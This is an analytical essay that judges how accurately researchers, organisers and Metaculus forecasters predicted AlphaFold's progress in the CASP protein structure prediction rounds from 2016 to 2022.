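In their March 2018 overview of the 2016 round (CASP12), the CASP organisers, Moult and colleagues, expected the new contact methods to have "ever increasing usefulness" because genome sequencing was rapidly making alignments deeper. Contacts and structures did both improve in 2018, but the organisers' explanation was weaker than their forecast. Xu's 2018 program did much better on the CASP12 targets even with the 2016 alignments, so most of the next gain came from better networks rather than from the growth in sequence data that the organisers had emphasised.

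The organisers gave no number or date and did not say who would lead. They may have had firmer expectations in private, since a journal overview is meant to report results. But their published statement was as consistent with a contact precision of 50% in 2018 as with the actual 70%.

The same overview revisits an earlier belief that methods based on databases were reaching their limits and that matching experiment would require a return to physics. This belief was one reason CASP introduced a refinement category in 2008, in which groups start from a rough model and try to improve it. Ten years later the organisers judged the belief partly true, because three of the four best refinement methods at CASP12 simulated the motion of atoms. AlphaFold 2 then reached near-experimental accuracy with a network trained on databases, and used a physical force field only to tidy up its finished models.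 The organisers, like AlQuraishi, had expected physics to contribute more to reaching that accuracy than it did.

Before the 2018 round opened, the organisers also wrote in CASP's announcement, *13th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, that they hoped for "even more spectacular progress", especially from contact prediction, and that there would be surprises. Their plans for the round give a slightly better idea of what they expected. They renamed the free-modelling category "topology" and reserved it for domains where the submitted models were of relatively low accuracy. Domains that most groups modelled well would go into a separate high-accuracy category. The new name suggests that they expected most targets without templates to remain a test of finding the right fold. This was a good guess for 2018, when the first AlphaFold's median GDT_TS on free-modelling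 targets was 59, but not for 2020.

Liu and colleagues, who developed the contact predictor DeepContact, were bolder. In the abstract of their December 2017 paper, they wrote that their results suggested "we are near a paradigm shift" in modelling without templates. They were more careful in the discussion, where they made the shift depend on better folding programs that can use the extra distance information in the network's output. They also suggested that such programs could take account of how probable each contact was, instead of treating every listed contact as true.

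Both suggestions resemble what the first AlphaFold did a year later, and of these early public statements, this one described the coming method most accurately. The group judged network depth less well. It argued that a few layers were enough and that the much deeper network of its rival RaptorX-Contact was harder to train and more prone to overfitting, but DeepMind won in 2018 with 220 residual blocks. The word "near" is too vague to score, because the shift could be either the first AlphaFold, which arrived after one year, or AlphaFold 2, which arrived after three.

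By late 2018, some specialists expected a particular group to win. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* recalls a "buzz" around Xu's group, whose preprint on distances had shown promising results on some of that year's targets. The groups had already submitted their models by then, so people were guessing the outcome of finished work. They correctly saw that distances mattered but picked the wrong group. AlQuraishi wrote down this expectation only after the results were out, and nobody seems to have attached a probability to it.

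### AlQuraishi's forecast and his correction

AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (December 2018) contains the earliest of these forecasts to give both a number and a date. He extended the free-modelling trend to a mean GDT_TS of about 85 in 2022, and wrote that people could then call the problem solved for a protein's overall fold, though not for its fine detail.

This statement was conditional, and he gave several reasons to doubt that the condition would be met. New ideas were needed, and waiting for more data would not help because laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate. He also thought some people had left the meeting too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur. That last doubt was reasonable after a single result, but it proved badly wrong, because the company made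 a larger gain in the next round.

After CASP14 some people on Twitter quoted the essay as a successful prediction. AlQuraishi refused the credit. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he explained what he had really expected in 2018:

| Expectation in 2018 | Expected date | AlphaFold 2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 | 2022 | 92.4 on all targets, 87.0 on free-modelling targets |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |
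| Most targets above 90 GDT_TS | Late 2020s | 58 of 92 domains above 90 |

He did not publish the last expectation in 2018, so his memory is the only evidence for it. But people who misremember their forecasts usually remember them as more accurate than they were, and this recollection makes his error look larger.

His forecast was closer for the overall fold than for the fine detail. His 2018 trend line covered free-modelling targets, and AlphaFold 2's median of 87.0 on those falls inside the range he gave for 2022. He was therefore wrong about the fold mainly in its date, by one CASP round, but he was wrong about scores above 90 by about eight years. He had treated the fold and the fine detail as separate stages, several years apart, and AlphaFold 2 completed both at once.

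Just before CASP14, he guessed about 80 by the same reasoning, assuming that DeepMind had again achieved in two years what he expected to take four. He had allowed for DeepMind's speed but not for the possibility that the fine detail would be predicted early too.

Others in the field seem to have held similar views. In December 2020, a doctoral student who had attended the meeting wrote in Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* that they thought nobody had expected a solution so quickly. The student had chosen to research structure prediction assuming that the problem would take several more years of work along many lines to solve, and now wondered about changing topics.

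A choice of research subject is better evidence of what someone expected than a remark, because a wrong choice can waste years of work. It isn't conclusive, since a student who saw a 20% chance of an early solution might reasonably have made the same choice. The claim about what everyone else expected is an impression formed within days of the results, not a survey.

### A breakthrough before 2031

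Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, had a question on whether there would be a breakthrough before 2031 in accurately predicting protein structure. From early 2019, its users reportedly put the chance above 80%. This estimate shows that a group of interested forecasters considered a breakthrough likely nearly two years before AlphaFold 2. They already knew the CASP13 results, however, so it cannot show what people foresaw in 2017.

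It shows much less about when they expected it. The period up to 2031 included six CASP rounds, from 2020 to 2030. Suppose a breakthrough could come only at one of these, with the same chance p each time. An overall chance of 80% then requires

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.80

which gives p ≈ 24%. On this assumption the forecasters gave CASP14 roughly one chance in four, which would have been a very good forecast.

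But they could have reached the same total even if they thought an early breakthrough was unlikely. If the chances in the six rounds were 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 40%, each assuming no earlier breakthrough, the total would be about 83%. Someone with these estimates would have been very surprised by the 2020 result. This second pattern is probably closer to what specialists believed, since AlQuraishi expected the fine detail only in the late 2020s. Asking for forecasts at several deadlines, such as 2021, 2025 and 2031, would have distinguished the two patterns.

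AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, but forecasters later put the chance of one at 99%. They evidently expected whatever the definition still required to follow well before the deadline. A strict definition makes a question easier to settle, but this one excluded the event most people cared about. CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins while the forecasters were still waiting for a result that qualified.

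### A forecast that named DeepMind

On 1 October 2020, two months before the CASP14 results, Benaich and Hogarth (2020) published a list of predictions about artificial intelligence in *State of AI Report 2020*. According to a summary by Experfy, the sixth was that DeepMind would make a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery "beyond AlphaFold". This prediction was right about the company and the field, and it is the only forecast in this section with a deadline close enough to make its timing informative.

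Whether the forecast came true depends on how strictly one reads it. AlphaFold 2 was a major breakthrough in structural biology but not yet in drug discovery, and readers could disagree about whether a new version of AlphaFold is "beyond" the original. The report's predictions covered the next 12 months, which includes the CASP14 announcement, but Experfy describes them as predictions for 2021, which would exclude it. It still seems fair to read the forecast generously and count it as a success, because its main point was that DeepMind would soon do something important again.

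This forecast was easier to make than those from 2017 and 2018. DeepMind had won CASP13 on its first attempt, and by October 2020 the groups had already submitted their CASP14 models. The prediction was also one of at least seven on a varied list, and a longer list is more likely to include something that comes true. It didn't specify an accuracy, so a GDT_TS of 75 in free modelling might have satisfied it as well as the actual 87.0.

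Here are the main statements scored by the same standard:

| Source | Made in | Direction | Size | Date | Group responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | December 2017 | Right | "Paradigm shift" | "Near" | None named |
| Moult and colleagues | March 2018 | Right | None | None | None named |
| Specialists who favoured Xu | Late 2018 | Right | None | CASP13 | Wrong |
| AlQuraishi | December 2018, partly recalled in 2020 | Right | Close for the fold, too low for fine detail | Two to eight years too late | Doubted that DeepMind's advantage would recur |
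| Metaculus users | Early 2019 | Right | A strictly defined breakthrough | Before 2031 | None named |
| Benaich and Hogarth | October 2020 | Right | "Major" | Within a year | Right |

Everyone who published a forecast got the direction right, but that deserves only modest credit. Contact precision had already risen in two successive CASP rounds by the end of 2016, and people who expect little change seldom publish that view. The absence of checkable accuracy figures from every statement before CASP13 is more informative, since CASP had been publishing suitable scores for years. Some forecasters may have made better predictions in private or in places few people read. If so, those predictions had little influence on the field, given how surprised its members were.

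### The opposite mistake at CASP15

After AlphaFold 2, forecasters erred in the other direction and overestimated DeepMind's chances. On 8 December 2021, Metaculus opened the question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), which was about CASP15, to be held in 2022. Alphabet is DeepMind's parent company. The 127 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the question resolved as "no" on 13 December 2022.

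DeepMind did not enter CASP15, but other groups used the AlphaFold code it had released in 2021. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Yang Zhang told Nature, and the journal's *After AlphaFold* reported that the most successful approaches incorporated the system.

The forecasters had apparently paid too little attention to whether the favourite would take part. The chance of a win is

P(win) = P(enter) × P(win if entered)

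A 90% forecast that DeepMind would win required at least a 90% chance that it would enter, even if it was certain to win once it entered. It had entered the two previous rounds, but that is very little evidence that it would enter a third, particularly when it had already achieved its goal.

In an essay written for Metaculus in late 2021, before the competition, one forecaster expected Alphabet to win if it entered, but thought the chance of it entering was only about even. The forecaster put the overall chance of an Alphabet win at 40%, which implies a chance of about 80% if it entered.

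The essay gives several reasons to doubt that Alphabet would enter CASP. The best models were already so accurate that the existing scores left no room for another improvement as large as AlphaFold 2's, and CASP might drop or change its general category. Alphabet had also just founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, so its next demonstration might be a practical application for which CASP was the wrong setting. Rivals could also catch up by using AlphaFold's published code. All of this was public when the question opened.

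Such forecasts are often scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. The crowd's 90% scores 0.81 and the essay's 40% scores 0.16. One question isn't enough to show that the essay's writer was the better forecaster, because events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. But the writer identified the actual reason for the outcome, which is better evidence of good judgement than the score alone.

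Forecasters also had time to correct their predictions. The question stayed open until 31 October 2022, after CASP15's summer prediction season had ended. By then DeepMind's absence was settled, though perhaps few forecasters knew about it.

Forecasters could not have answered this question from CASP scores, because a company's decision to compete depends on its plans, its publicity and what it still has to prove. If the question had been whether the winning system would use AlphaFold, 90% would have been a good forecast.
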